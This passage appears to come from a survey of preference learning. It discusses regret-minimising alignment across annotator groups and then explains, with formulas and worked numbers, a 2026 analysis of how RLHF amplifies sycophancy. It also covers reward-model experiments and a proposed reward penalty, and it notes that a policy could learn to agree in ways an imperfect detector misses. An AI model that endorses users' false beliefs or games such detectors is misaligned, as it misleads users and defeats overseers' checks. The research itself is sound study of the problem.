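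Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO to train a separate language model for each type of annotator. They then combine the models into one policy that minimises the largest regret, where a type's regret is how much it loses compared with its own best policy. Unlike max-min training, minimising regret doesn't give priority to a group just because its scores are low whatever the model writes.

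The EM test used a population whose members mostly agreed, which limited how much a mixture of groups could improve the estimate. A model with two groups might do much better than one with a single group if people wanted opposite things, as the mathematics annotators do. The test shows that allowing for more groups can make the estimate worse, but it doesn't show that groups are unnecessary.

### When people prefer to hear that they are right

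All these methods try to follow people's preferences more closely, which is a problem if people prefer something harmful. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how preference training increases it.

For one prompt that expresses a false belief, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that endorse the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that endorse it, and $m_0$ the average over those that don't. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then endorses the belief with probability

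$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training increases sycophancy on the prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the reference model endorses the belief in 20 percent of its responses, and those responses all have a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. The trained model endorses it 29 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 97 percent at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model endorsed it only once in 100,000 responses, training at $\beta=0.1$ would raise the rate to only 0.15 percent. A bad reward can therefore go unnoticed when the reference model almost never endorses the false belief.

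Average rewards determine the direction of the change only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. Suppose the corrective responses all have a reward of 1, while 90 percent of the agreeing ones have a reward of 0 and the other 10 percent have a reward of 2, for an average of 0.2. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often, training lowers the share of agreeing responses to 38 percent at $\beta=1$ but raises it above 99.9 percent at $\beta=0.1$, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses with the highest reward.

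Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and corrective responses to the preference labels. If the population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a corrective one. This average can be negative even when most comparisons slightly favour agreement. If an agreeing response beats nine corrective ones 55 percent of the time each but beats a tenth only 5 percent of the time, the average is −0.11, which favours correction. When the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right, the preference for agreement has to be strong enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

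One experiment tested whether real rewards favour agreeing with the user. It used factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

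They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the one with the highest reward is selected. As N increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, even though they had measured the gap on a different model's responses. Across all the questions, the model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

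These experiments support the account of how optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward, but they don't establish where the tilt comes from. Annotators may like agreement, or the reward model may fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The second explanation is plausible because the questions came from factual benchmarks. Researchers would have to examine the labels as well as the rewards to separate the two explanations. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

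Pooling preference data can teach sycophancy whether or not people disagree. Suppose half of the users hold one political view, half hold the opposite, and everyone prefers answers that agree with the view in the prompt. Their political opinions largely cancel in the pooled data, but their shared preference for agreement remains. A reward that can detect agreement will then favour it whichever view the prompt expresses. This counts as success if the standard is following the majority or winning comparisons.

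Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the effect is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. If they are right, comparisons on Chatbot Arena would be especially likely to reward sycophancy, since users there vote on answers to their own questions.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt. The developer subtracts

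$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

from the reward of every response that endorses the false belief. When agreeing responses all score 0.5 higher than the others, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the advantage disappears. Among policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution, so it changes as little else as possible. A developer would more realistically use one penalty for all prompts, which controls sycophancy only on average. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this correction. It also requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways that it misses.
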